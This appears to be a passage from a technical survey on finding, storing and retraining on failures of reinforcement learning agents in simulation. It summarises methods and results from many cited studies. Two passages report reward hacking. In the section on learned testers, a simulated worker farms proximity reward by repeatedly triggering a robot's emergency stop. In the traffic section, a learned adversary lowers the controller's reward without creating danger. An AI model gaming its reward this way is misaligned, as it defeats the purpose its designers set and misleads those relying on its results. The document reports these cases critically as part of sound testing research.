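These failures were avoidable, because the reference path continues from each boundary state to the end of the level. However, an agent might never reach those states in normal play, so 38% isn't its normal failure rate. The figures also compare agents only with one another, so they don't show whether the method finds more failures than random testing would. Finally, the method needs a search program that can complete the task, which is easier to build for a platform game than for motorway traffic.

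### Breeding failures

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters the most promising ones, and repeats this over many generations. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use one to breed failing episodes. Their tool, STARLA, starts from 1,500 random episodes and prefers those that do badly on any of three measures:

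- The total reward, since a low one often means trouble.
- The probability of a fault, as predicted by a classifier that has learned from earlier episodes. This catches dangerous episodes with a high reward, such as fast but reckless driving.
- The agent's certainty, which is the average margin between the probability of its chosen action and that of its second choice. An agent that nearly did something else is easy to tip into doing it.

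To combine two episodes, STARLA finds a point where the agent was in a similar state in both, then joins the beginning of one to the end of the other. It counts two states as similar if, for every action, the agent expects nearly the same reward in both. For one task, this reduced about 250,000 states to 1,035 groups. STARLA also alters single steps. After at most ten generations of these changes, it runs the resulting episodes with the agent to check whether the agent actually fails.

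Zolfagharian and colleagues tried this on two standard exercises. In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and a fault occurs when the cart moves too far from the centre. In Mountain Car, the agent has to drive out of a valley without going over the edge on the left.

| Task | Episodes allowed | Faults, random testing | Faults, STARLA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, starting episodes free | 5,441 | 1,789 | 2,367 | 32% |
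| Cart-Pole, starting episodes counted | 6,941 | 2,291 | 2,861 | 25% |
| Mountain Car, starting episodes free | 2,948 | 390 | 466 | 19% |
| Mountain Car, starting episodes counted | 4,448 | 591 | 657 | 11% |

The rows that count the starting episodes are the fairer comparison for a team that has to run those episodes itself. The gains are modest, and failures weren't rare among random episodes, occurring in a third of them in Cart-Pole and 13% in Mountain Car. So the experiment doesn't show whether STARLA would find a fault that occurs once in 100,000 episodes.

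Some of the failures also required the testers to intervene. When the agent departed from a bred episode during the final check, they replaced its current state with the corresponding one from the episode to steer it back. The two states were usually very similar, and Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that real sensors are noisy anyway, but a failure reproduced this way may depend on the noise.

### Following the near misses

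Bayesian optimisation suits simulators that are slow to run. The tester runs a few scenarios and fits a statistical model to the results. For every scenario not yet tried, the model predicts a score, such as the smallest gap between two cars, and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The tester next runs a scenario where the predicted gap is small or the uncertainty is large, updates the model, and repeats. This can work well when scenarios have only a handful of parameters. With dozens, a few hundred runs leave most of the space unexplored, and the model has too little data to predict reliably.

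In the cross-entropy method, the tester draws perhaps 1,000 scenarios from a probability distribution, keeps the 100 with the smallest gaps, refits the distribution to those 100, and draws again. Each new batch should bring the agent closer to failure. The tester can also estimate how often the agent would fail under the original distribution by giving less weight to failures that the new distribution has made more common. This correction is called importance sampling.

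Uesato and colleagues decided against the cross-entropy method because they recorded only whether the humanoid fell. With one fall in 110,000 episodes, they would have needed far more than 300,000 episodes to collect enough falls to fit a distribution. They could perhaps have used the head's lowest height as a score, since they defined a fall by head height. That would have helped only if the humanoid also came close to falling in scenarios similar to those in which it fell.

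Adaptive multilevel splitting also starts from the worst scenarios but doesn't fit a distribution to them. That makes it better suited to problems with many parameters, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). It breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. Let s(x) be the score, with a failure whenever it falls below γ, and set decreasing levels from L₀ = ∞ down to L_K = γ. Then:

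$$P(s(x) < \gamma) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\left(s(x) < L_k \mid s(x) < L_{k-1}\right)$$

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) applies the method to self-driving cars. With invented numbers, it goes like this:

1. Run 1,000 random scenarios and record the smallest gap in each.
2. Discard the 900 with the largest gaps. If the remaining 100 all have gaps under 12 metres, then 12 metres is the first level, and the chance of getting below it is about 0.1.
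3. Copy the survivors and vary the copies until there are 1,000 scenarios again, rejecting any variation that brings the gap back above 12 metres. Variations towards unusual conditions also face a higher chance of rejection, so that common conditions stay common.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new scenarios, until enough of them end in a collision.

The method is adaptive because the results determine the levels. Suppose the algorithm passes four levels, each with a probability of 0.1, and half of the last 1,000 scenarios are collisions. The estimated probability of a collision is then 0.1⁴ × 0.5, or 1 in 20,000. This estimate takes 4,600 runs, plus those that step 3 rejects. With 4,600 random runs, the testers would have a 79% chance of seeing no collision.

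*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) adapts step 3 to whole drives. The algorithm copies a surviving drive up to some moment and simulates the rest again, so the copy starts in the same dangerous situation and may end worse. The estimate converges on the true probability as the number of simulations grows. With a finite number, splitting can still miss a failure that gives no warning, because the algorithm discards a scenario at the first level if the gap looks safe until just before the crash.

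### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues had no near misses to learn from, so they used the training log. An agent fails often while it is still learning, and they assumed that it later fails in roughly the same situations, only less often. They trained a second network on those early episodes to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To test the finished agent, they drew many random starting conditions, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

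The predictor was compared with random testing on five humanoid agents and five agents that drove a car in a racing simulator. For driving, the predictor found a crash after a median of 5 episodes and random testing after 1,000, with a typical speed-up of 198 times. For the humanoid, the medians were 33 and 110,000 episodes, with a typical speed-up of 3,100 times. The gain in hours is smaller because the predictor also needs training, but finding a fall still took 76 minutes instead of 77 hours.

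They also tried replaying the starting conditions in which the agent had failed during training. This often beat random testing, but one of the five humanoids had learned to handle those particular cases, so it passed every replay even though it still failed from other starting conditions.

The predictor can also help estimate how often an agent fails. Testers sample riskier scenarios more often, in proportion to the square root of the predicted risk, and correct for this with importance sampling. To get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing. Teams can also use these estimates to choose between versions of an agent. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 had never fallen, so random testing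 couldn't rank them. With the predictor, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have picked on average.

All this depends on old failures resembling new ones. *DreamTest* (2026), which also uses a learned predictor to guide the search, identifies two ways that relying on old failures can distort results. The log may label an episode a failure even though the final agent handles it well, and a search that starts from known failures can find them again, which inflates its count. *DreamTest* therefore reruns every scenario with the final agent and counts only new failures. By that measure, the best versions of its method still found more failures on average than the alternatives on all three benchmarks.

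Testers can also use what they know about the task. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes a method that searches the parts of the parameter space where the task itself makes failure likely, while keeping the tests varied. It reduced testing effort by more than half compared with random testing. This is a far smaller gain than the predictor's, but the method doesn't need the training log, which an outside test team may not have.

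### Testers that learn

A tester can itself be a reinforcement learning agent that earns reward for making the controller fail. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated factory worker to get hit by a mobile robot. Only the worker was learning, since the robot ran a conventional controller that planned ahead using predictions of the worker's movements. The worker chose how fast to walk and how sharply to turn. Collisions counted unless the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind, since neither would be the robot's fault.

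Huck and colleagues used three starting positions and three laser scanner settings, with 20,000 attempts per run. The better of their two learned testers caused more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons (apparently nine set-ups with three random seeds each). One of the learned strategies exploited a design flaw, a gap between the areas covered by the robot's laser scanners.

The other learned tester won only 19 of the 27, because it had found an easier way to earn reward. It received between 100 and 200 points for a collision, but also up to one point per timestep for being close to the moving robot. So the worker would step in front of the robot, trigger its emergency stop, step back until it restarted, and repeat this until time ran out. At a distance of 1.25 metres, the reward is about 0.29 points per timestep, so about 350 such timesteps are worth as much as the mildest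 collision, ignoring discounting. Booth and colleagues saw designers make the same summing mistake with controllers, but here it weakens the test.

Huck and colleagues fixed it by rewarding the worker once, at the end of each attempt, for the riskiest moment in it. They saw no more of this behaviour, and computing time fell by between 19% and 61%, depending on the set-up. Without the fix, a team looking only at the low number of collisions might have concluded that the robot was fairly safe.

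### Telling a fault from a hopeless case

Some failures are unavoidable. If a lorry swerves into the lane one metre ahead of a fast car, no controller can prevent the crash, so the developers have nothing to repair. It is hard to prove that a failure was unavoidable because, according to *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, deciding whether a better agent would have avoided it is, in general, as hard as working out the best possible behaviour.

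Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, found a way to tell in many cases whether a crash was avoidable. They compare a hard scenario with a relaxed version of it, such as the same traffic with one car removed. Any moves that work in the hard scenario would also work in the relaxed one. If the agent gets through the hard scenario but crashes in the relaxed one, the crash was avoidable and the agent has a fault.

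When chance plays a part, they compare probabilities. Write P(h) and P(e) for the agent's probability of failure in the hard and easy versions, and P* for the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If the agent fails more often in the easy version, then:

$$P(e) > P(h) \geq P^{*}(h) \geq P^{*}(e)$$

So the agent fails in the easy version more often than it has to.

Eniser and colleagues tested this on a two-lane motorway game small enough for them to compute which failures were avoidable. The relaxation test identified 553 of 589 faults on average. In a second game, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, they found that at least half of the failures in the test scenarios were unavoidable. If a team added all of these failures to its failure library, at least half of the additions would be cases that retraining cannot fix.

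The test can show that an agent is faulty, but it can't rule out a fault. An agent that fails both versions may be faulty or may be facing two impossible scenarios. Chance can also produce a false alarm. Eniser and colleagues estimate each probability from 50 runs and compare a scenario with up to 500 harder ones, any of which might look easy through luck. They leave proper confidence bounds to future work. The test also requires the relaxed version to be easier. In their game the other cars keep a constant speed, so removing one changes nothing else. On a real motorway, drivers stuck behind a slow car would speed up once it was gone, which could make the scenario harder.

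Comparing related scenarios can also reveal problems that fall short of failure. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) covers robots whose neural networks turn camera images and written instructions into movement. The study compared pairs of related runs, more than 11,000 in total, to check how the robot carried out its task as well as whether it finished. The comparisons revealed robustness and safety problems that a check on the final result can't detect.

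### Many failures or many kinds

Developers learn little from seeing the same crash repeatedly. Huck and colleagues sorted the robot's collisions into up to nine types, using features such as direction and speed. The better of the two learned testers usually caused more collisions than random movement, but it found more types in only four of the nine set-ups, and fewer in one.

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, searched for variety directly. One of their methods, MAP-Elites, sorts runs into a grid according to how the agent behaved. For a spacecraft, the grid records where it first touches the ground and how fast it is falling. The algorithm keeps the run with the lowest reward in each cell, alters the scenarios behind those runs, and tries to fill more cells. Novelty search ignores the reward and looks only for new behaviour.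 Mazouni and colleagues compared both with MDPFuzz, an earlier tool that favours scenarios leading to unfamiliar sequences of states. This is how many more or fewer faults each method found than random testing, with 5,000 tests:

| Method | Two-legged walker | Spacecraft landing | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | +30% | +206% | +12% |
| Novelty search | +56% | +152% | −23% |
| MDPFuzz | +17% | about the same | −27% |

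In the taxi task, where the agent drives passengers around a small grid of streets, two of the three methods did worse than picking scenarios at random. The results of novelty search also depended heavily on how the testers described behaviour. For the walker, one description nearly doubled the number of faults found, while with another, the search found about 20% fewer faults than random testing.

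How varied the failures appear depends on what the testers measure. In the spacecraft task, MAP-Elites found 189% more kinds of failing behaviour than random testing, but the final positions in those failures were up to 30% closer together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many different places and then crashed on the same edge of the landscape, which developers might count as many faults or as one.

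Until recently, a team that wanted to try several of these methods had to connect each one to its simulator separately. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that provides a common connection for simulators with the interface most researchers use. The tool wraps the two commands that every such simulator has, which reset the scenario and advance it by a step. Testers can insert their own code before and after each command to change the scenario, corrupt what the agent observes, or log what happened. The tool doesn't yet run tests in parallel, and Gross and colleagues haven't studied it with external driving simulators such as Carla, so for now it suits research exercises better than vehicle development.

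Gross and colleagues' trials show why it helps to use several methods. In the spacecraft task, an evolutionary search and a fuzzing search each found tight clusters of failures. Random testing showed more broadly that the agent is especially unsafe when something pushes the spacecraft down and to the right.

They also ran the relaxation test on Cart-Pole, treating a pole that leans less as the easier case, and found more than 100 faults. Some of these may be false alarms, because leaning less is not always easier. A pole that leans left while swinging right may come to rest upright, but one that starts upright with the same swing will tip over to the right unless the cart catches it. Someone would have to check the pole's speed in each case before calling it a fault.

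### When the search finds nothing

A failure found in simulation proves that the agent mishandles that scenario, provided that the failure was avoidable and the simulator is accurate. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the agent is good or that the search is bad. The search was bad both when the worker kept triggering the robot's emergency stop and when one humanoid passed a replay of old failures.

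If testers draw scenarios at random, with the frequency at which they occur in practice, a long run without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, as a later section explains. A guided search without failures doesn't, because it selects scenarios for other reasons. Importance sampling can make it possible to estimate the failure rate from a guided search, but only if the search visits every kind of failure often enough. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if their predictor rates a dangerous scenario as safe, the estimated failure rate will often be too low. They suggest running random and guided tests side by side and using the random result if it turns up several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

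A team can also test the search method by running it on an earlier version of the agent with known faults, without giving it the failure library as a starting point. If the search misses those faults, finding no failures in the new version is very weak evidence that it is safe. If the search finds them, that is encouraging, although failures are easier to find in earlier versions because they occur more often.

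Like the acceptance set, a search covers only the conditions that the simulator can produce. If it finds no failures, the team can claim at most that the same method found faults in earlier versions but none in this one, within a stated search budget and range of conditions.

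## Saving failures and training on them

A failure found in testing is of little use in the next round unless the developers can reproduce it. They then have to train the agent to handle it without making the agent worse at everything else, which is harder.

### What to store

An entry in the failure library has to contain enough information to rebuild the scenario, which can be very little in a simple simulator. Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022), in *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, trained a car to follow another one on a straight road. They describe each scenario with four numbers: the car's own starting speed, the distance to the car ahead, and that car's starting and target speeds. Everything else stays the same, including the rule by which the car ahead accelerates and brakes.

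If the simulator has random gusts or sensor noise, the entry also needs the random seed. It needs the simulator's version number too, because an update to the tyre model can make an old failure disappear even though the agent hasn't improved. Even with the same seed, a retrained agent may face different disturbances. If the car now brakes earlier, the simulator may use its random numbers in a different order, so the gust that caused the crash may come at another moment or not at all. Developers can avoid this by storing the gust's time and strength in the entry.

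Some failures happen late in a long episode, and developers may want to restart just before them. This requires a snapshot of the whole simulator, including things the agent can't observe, such as what another driver is about to do. If the simulator can't load snapshots, developers can replay the recorded actions up to that point, as Tappler and colleagues do in Super Mario Bros. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) also mentions using a separate policy whose only task is to reach the saved state.

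The restart also has to come early enough for the controller to avoid the failure. If a fast car restarts a tenth of a second before a crash, the controller learns nothing useful. *RoboCoEvo* (2026), which describes a way of training robots on variations of their failures, therefore requires that a starting point for practising prevention not already show the failure.

To train on an entry, developers can run the scenario from the beginning, start episodes at a saved state, start them anywhere in a region around that state, or give the agent a recording of safe behaviour from that state.

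### Running saved scenarios again

Dagdanov and colleagues run saved scenarios from the beginning. They call each round a generation, and the procedure goes like this:

1. Train the controller for 300,000 steps with random starting conditions.
2. Run 8,192 scenarios in search of a low time to collision, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which it is closing.
3. Add these scenarios to the library, labelled with the generation.
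4. Resume training with the existing network for another 300,000 steps, taking half of the scenarios from the library. Then go back to step 2.

Each controller went through three generations of retraining. The probability that a training episode uses a scenario from generation k is:

$$P_k = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{k+1}{\sum_{g=1}^{G+1} g}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \ldots, G$$

If G is the latest generation in the library, these probabilities add up to one half, and the other half of the episodes keep their random starting conditions. By the third retraining, the library contains generations 0, 1 and 2, which supply 8.3%, 16.7% and 25% of the episodes. This concentrates training on the agent's most recent weaknesses, but older failures soon become rare. With ten generations in the library, the first would supply only 0.9% of the episodes.

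This library keeps every scenario the search tried, including those the car handled easily, so it is not strictly a failure library. The choice of search method therefore matters, because random sampling fills the library mostly with harmless scenarios, while a guided search produces a larger share of crashes and near misses.

The agent also practises on only a small part of the library. An episode lasts at most 250 steps, so 300,000 steps are about 1,200 full-length episodes, of which the library supplies about 600. In the first retraining, the agent would meet around 7% of the 8,192 stored scenarios, or somewhat more if crashes cut many episodes short. This limited exposure probably makes individual cases harder to memorise. Searching uses most of the simulation steps, up to 2 million per generation.

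Dagdanov and colleagues report that collisions in random scenarios fell with each generation, but they show this only as a percentage of the collisions in generation 0 and give no counts. They do give counts for the final agents, which they tested on 1,000 risky scenarios that the agents had not seen:

| Search method used to fill the library | Collisions in 1,000 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Grid | 328 ± 21 |
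| Random sampling | 182 ± 15 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 137 ± 17 |
| Cross-entropy method | 105 ± 25 |
| Adaptive multilevel splitting | 27 ± 12 |

The agent whose library came from random sampling is a fair stand-in for one that trained for longer, since its library only gave it more random scenarios. The agent that used splitting had 85% fewer collisions than the random-sampling agent. However, splitting was also one of the three methods that supplied the test scenarios, which may have favoured the agent that had practised on similar ones. The margins come from repeating the test with five random seeds, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

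A conventional rule-based controller had no collisions in the same 1,000 scenarios, so all 27 collisions were avoidable. The best learned controller was still less safe than the rule-based one. More training may not make the learned controllers as safe, because they were trained with a discount factor of 0.95, which gives little weight to a crash several seconds away.

Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, offer stronger evidence because they tested their agents on recorded traffic. They trained two controllers, a brake assistant and an adaptive cruise control, under the rule that the car must never hit the car ahead or drive backwards. After 200,000 steps of ordinary training, a search program looked for behaviour of the car ahead that made the agent break the rule. It produced ten starting positions and speeds, each with a pattern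 of acceleration, and the agent trained on those. The search ran again every ten training iterations, so the agent trained on its latest failures rather than on a growing library.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained some agents without an adversary and others against a learned one, a reinforcement learning agent that drove the car ahead and earned reward when the controller lost it. They trained ten policies with each method. The test traffic came from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They had split its trajectories into 70% for training and 30% for testing, which left 28,037 test scenarios, and they added as many random ones. These are the average collision rates:

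| Training method | Brake assistant, HighD | Brake assistant, random | Cruise control, HighD | Cruise control, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 4.59% | 6.05% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Learned adversary | 2.70% | 3.59% | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| Search for violations | 0.015% | 0.025% | 0 | 0 |

On the HighD traffic, the brake assistant's collisions fell from about 1,290 per policy to about four. These scenarios were new, and nobody chose them for resembling the training failures, so what the agent learned from those failures carried over to other traffic.

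The traffic was fairly simple, though, with one straight lane and one car ahead that always started far enough away for the agent to avoid a crash. Wang and colleagues made each 20-second scenario by cutting a recorded acceleration pattern to 10 seconds and then appending the same pattern in reverse.

They attribute the learned adversary's weaker results to how it was rewarded. It earned reward for keeping the controller's reward low, which it could do without creating danger. The simulated factory worker did something similar by repeatedly triggering a robot's emergency stop.

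### Starting where things went wrong

When a failure happens late in an episode, most of the steps in a full replay only lead up to it. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead start some training episodes directly in states that the agent handles badly. They find these states with a version of the relaxation test. Before training, a program generates 500 or 1,000 pairs of states, each with one state easier than the other. At 50 points during training, the program runs the agent several times from both states in each pair. If the agent always earns less reward from the easier state, the program adds that state to a collection of bugs. A bug found in several tests is added each time, so training episodes are more likely to start from it.

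The probability of starting an episode from a bug depends on how steady the training is:

$$p = \alpha(1 - \Delta)$$

Here Δ is the average change in reward from one episode to the next, as a fraction of the highest reward, and α is a ceiling that the developers set, usually 0.5. At that value, if the reward changes by 20% on average, 40% of the episodes start from bugs. If the reward changes more, a larger share of the episodes are ordinary ones.

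Eniser and colleagues tried this in six simple games and driving simulations. The number of bugs clearly fell in two of them, landing a spacecraft and driving on a motorway. Gains were mild in two tasks on small grids, avoiding moving obstacles and going to an object. Results were mixed for crossing an intersection and for a two-legged walker. At the intersection, agents in one of the higher reward ranges had more bugs than agents with ordinary training.

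The researchers counted bugs in the same pool of states that supplied the starting points, so even the clear gains may not extend to other states. A bug in this study means only that the agent could have earned more reward, which need not be dangerous. Training with this method also produced high-reward agents somewhat less often.

Returning to the worst states can waste training if no agent could do well there. Gros and colleagues deal with this by estimating how much the agent could still improve. Every 10,000 episodes, their method pauses training and evaluates the agent from its ordinary starting positions and from an archive of states it has visited. When the goal is to reach a finish line, for example, it runs enough simulations per state to estimate the probability of success to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. It then calculates the regret of each state s:

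$$\hat{R}(s) = E_{\text{best}}(s) - E_{\pi}(s)$$

E_π(s) is the current agent's result from that state, and E_best(s) is the best result from any earlier evaluation of a similar state. Without such an evaluation, E_best(s) is 1, the highest possible value. One version of the method starts more episodes in states with high regret, while another uses experience from those episodes more often in training.

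Gros and colleagues tested the regret estimate on a racetrack with a narrow passage, where the car's attempts to accelerate sometimes fail at random. Without the estimate, the method spent too much training in the passage, where even an ideal driver would often crash. Teams waste training in the same way if their library includes unavoidable failures. However, the estimate treats the best result so far as the best possible. If every version of an agent has failed in some state, the estimated regret there drops to about zero, so the state gets little extra training even if developers could fix the fault.

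On an example map, the method reached the finish line with a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.5 for standard deep Q-learning and 0.65 for Go-Explore, which returns to rarely visited states. Gros and colleagues measured this from the original starting line, so the figures don't cover repaired failures or unfamiliar maps. The averages in their main comparisons also leave out training runs in which the agent never found the goal. On one of the three maps in those comparisons, the method did about as well as the alternatives.

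In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Donti and colleagues (2025) save regions instead of single states. When a robot hits an obstacle, their method takes the state just before the collision and replaces each number with a small range, such as 0.03 to 0.08 for the reading from one distance sensor. If two regions are similar enough, it merges them into one that covers both. Each new episode starts in a saved region with probability ε, or anywhere in the environment with probability 1 − ε, and ε falls steadily during training.

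They applied this to PPO and TRPO, two standard training algorithms, in versions that increase a penalty for as long as the agent exceeds a safety limit. This is the share of training steps in which the agents broke their limits:

| Task | PPO | PPO with restarts | TRPO | TRPO with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, speed limit | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Running robot, speed limit | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
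| Navigation, collisions | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Power grid, overloads | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The table measures safety during training, which matters most for a robot that learns in the real world. It is less informative about the finished agent. By the end of training, the agents in the two speed-limit tasks stayed within their limits with or without restarts, and those trained without restarts earned more reward.

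In the power grid task, restarts led to more violations, although Marzari and colleagues report that the agents became better at managing the grid over time. The researchers saved exact states instead of regions for this task because nearly identical grid states can develop very differently.

They also used a verification tool to calculate how much of each of three regions saved during training would lead the trained navigation agents to collide. The agents trained with restarts did better in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the third region, for example, restarts reduced the share for PPO without the adjustable penalty from 0.59% to 0.22%, but raised it for TRPO from 0.8% to 1%. This tests known failures, although it covers the whole region around them. It also favours the agents trained with restarts, since the regions came from their training.

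### Giving the agent an example

An agent that starts in a dangerous state still has to discover a safe action by trial and error, and at the edge of a pit most attempts end the same way. Tappler and colleagues therefore give it examples. A program takes one successful run through a level of Super Mario Bros., alters it over 5,000 episodes with a genetic algorithm, and keeps the runs that still succeed. The repair then works as follows:

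1. Test the agent in the boundary states, where a wrong move makes the loss certain, and list the failures.
2. Select the parts of the successful runs that took place near those failures.
3. Let the unrepaired agent play, and record its normal behaviour.
4. Train the network on a mixture of both, and gradually raise the share of examples from zero to one half.
5. Let the agent play another 5,000 episodes while it keeps learning from the examples and its new experience.
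6. Repeat the tests. If the agent still fails any, start another repair that covers both the old and the new failures.

For comparison, Tappler and colleagues gave the same agent 15,000 more episodes of ordinary training, doubling its total. They ran each procedure five times from the same starting agent.

In level 4, doubling the training did not help and could make the agent less safe. The first repair fixed most of the known failures but caused new ones elsewhere and lowered the agent's overall safety. The second repair fixed most of the remaining failures. After it, only one test still failed, in three of the five runs.

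The tests were more misleading in level 3. After the first repair, the agent failed almost none of them, but its reward was low because it now failed at a point in the level that no test covered. Tappler and colleagues added examples from around that point, and after the second repair the reward rose and test failures stayed rare. A team that looked only at its saved failures would probably have stopped after the first repair.

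In both levels, the same tests guided the repairs and measured safety. The tests and the examples also came from the same successful run, so the examples were bound to pass close to the tested states. The tests did vary what happened next by replacing 1% of the agent's actions with random ones.

They repeated the experiment in a game in which the agent has to cross several rooms without stepping in lava. One repair reduced the share of failed tests to 0.62%. The paper's text gives the original share as 16%, but the scale of its chart ends at 3%, so the correct figure is probably 1.6%.

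In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) get their training examples from the test log. Their tool, Delta, searches for failures for two hours and records everything the agent does. It then trains a second agent, the challenger, on those recordings alone. Delta runs both agents from many new starting points and saves every run in which the challenger earns more reward than the original agent. He, Shi and colleagues used these runs to retrain the original agent.

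They then tested the retrained agent in two ways. They replayed the old failures, and they ran the same two-hour search again on the new agent:

| Task | Failures found before retraining | Old failures that remain | Failures found by the new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 77.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | 167.2 | 0 | 37.4 |
| Acrobot, a two-part pendulum | 1,183.6 | 118.2 | 265.0 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 154.4 | 40.0 | 106.2 |
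| Walker2D, a two-legged robot | 251.8 | 5.6 | 105.0 |

The counts are averages over five runs. For Hopper, retraining removed 74% of the old failures, but the new search found only 31% fewer failures than the first search. For Walker2D, the figures were 98% and 58%. A team that replayed only its saved failures would have thought the agents were much safer than they were.

The gap may be due to overfitting to the old failures, but it could also arise because the new search looks for the retrained agent's weaknesses, while the library holds those of its predecessor. A team would deploy the retrained agent, so the new search is the more relevant test. Even so, the counts measure how many failures a search can find in two hours, not how often the agent would fail in normal use. In Mountain Car and Acrobot, a "failure" also means only that the agent was too slow or scored too low.

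### Forgetting and overfitting

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights. Each training step adjusts those weights to fit the latest experience. If that experience includes only wet roads, nothing in the calculation prevents a change that makes the car worse on dry ones. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a parking controller can forget earlier skills. The agents learned four kinds of parking in sequence, training for 500,000 steps on each. When training moved from perpendicular to diagonal parking, agents trained with either PPO or another algorithm, Drama, lost much of what they had learned. Agents trained with a third algorithm, SAC, which reuses stored experience, kept the old skills as long as enough samples from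 the earlier tasks remained in the store. PPO learns from recent episodes and then discards them. Dagdanov and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used PPO, so their agents kept practising ordinary driving only if ordinary scenarios stayed in the training.

Forgetting can also undo much of the benefit of a repair. *FailPoint-X* (2026) describes robots retrained on recordings of a person taking over when something had gone wrong. The robots became better at recovering from trouble, but their success rate from normal starting positions fell from 43.9% to 14.0%. Forgetting explains only part of this drop, because the operators had steered slowly with a hand controller, and robots that copied their pace often ran out of time.

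Another problem is that an agent trained on a small library may learn the individual cases and little else. Eniser and colleagues ran into this on a task where the agent had to go to an object and had few bugs to practise on. They lowered the limit on bug starts from 0.5 to 0.35 because higher values could reduce the agent's reward from ordinary starting positions.

The usual remedy is to create variations of each failure. *F4R* (2026) rebuilds a real robot's failure in simulation and changes only the conditions that contributed to it. If a robot dropped a cup because of where the cup stood, the method would move the cup and leave the lighting alone. This keeps the practice focused on the fault, but it depends on a correct diagnosis of the cause. If the lighting actually caused the drop, the robot would practise on hundreds of variations that don't address it.

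The variations also have to be possible. *SPHINX* (2026), which generates new driving scenarios from diagnosed failures, accepts only those that the simulator can run. This rules out scenarios that put two cars in the same place, but it may not rule out crashes that no driver could prevent.

### Protecting what the agent can already do

The simplest protection is to keep ordinary scenarios in the training. Dagdanov and colleagues use them for half of the episodes, and *RoboCoEvo* describes a one-to-one mix of original and corrective examples. None of these experiments shows that half is the best share, and *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) treats the share as a setting to adjust. In *FailPoint-X*, mixing only partly restored performance from normal starting positions. It raised the success rate from 14.0% to 27.5%, compared with 43.9% originally, and the robots lost some of their new ability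 to recover.

Gros and colleagues use the agent's performance to set the mix of archived states and ordinary starting positions. The archived states get a weight equal to the agent's average result from ordinary starts, kept between 0.2 and 0.8, and ordinary starts get the remainder. If the agent gets worse at its main task, that average falls and training shifts back towards ordinary starts. This shift can happen only at the next evaluation, however, which may be thousands of episodes later.

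Developers can also make the change gradually. When Tappler and colleagues raise the share of examples slowly from zero, they avoid a sudden jump in what the network is learning from. Marzari and colleagues give a mathematical reason for small changes. A training algorithm can't know in advance how well a changed policy π′ will perform, J(π′), so it makes an estimate, L(π′), from the old policy's runs. For training with restarts, they show that:

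$$\left|J(\pi') - L(\pi')\right| \leq \frac{4\alpha^2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[(1-\varepsilon)B + \varepsilon B'\right]$$

In this formula, α is the largest difference between the old and new policies in any state, and ε is again the probability of starting in a saved region. B is the most that a single action can change the expected return in episodes with ordinary starts, and B′ is the same quantity for episodes that start in saved regions. Because α is squared, halving it cuts the maximum error to a quarter. Restarts don't raise the maximum error, since B′ is no larger than B.

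This protection is weaker than it may seem. J(π′) is an average over ordinary and saved starts, so it can rise while the agent's performance from ordinary starts gets worse. The limit is also loose, since with γ = 0.99 and an α of only 0.01, the error could be almost four times B. Marzari and colleagues note that the theory doesn't hold for most practical algorithms.

Mixing and gradual change make regressions less likely but don't prevent them all, so the team still has to rerun the whole library and the development tests. In level 4 of Super Mario Bros., for example, rerunning only the failed tests would have made the first repair look successful. Replaying everything is usually practical in a simple simulator. After three generations, Dagdanov and colleagues' library would hold 24,576 scenarios of up to 25 seconds each. That is up to about 170 hours of simulated driving, but many scenarios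 can run at once.

Chance can produce false regressions. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of crashing in each of 400 scenarios, and retraining changes nothing. If the team runs every scenario once with each version, it should expect about 19 scenarios to pass with the old version and fail with the new one, and about 19 to appear repaired. To tell real changes from luck, the team has to run the affected scenarios many times with both versions.

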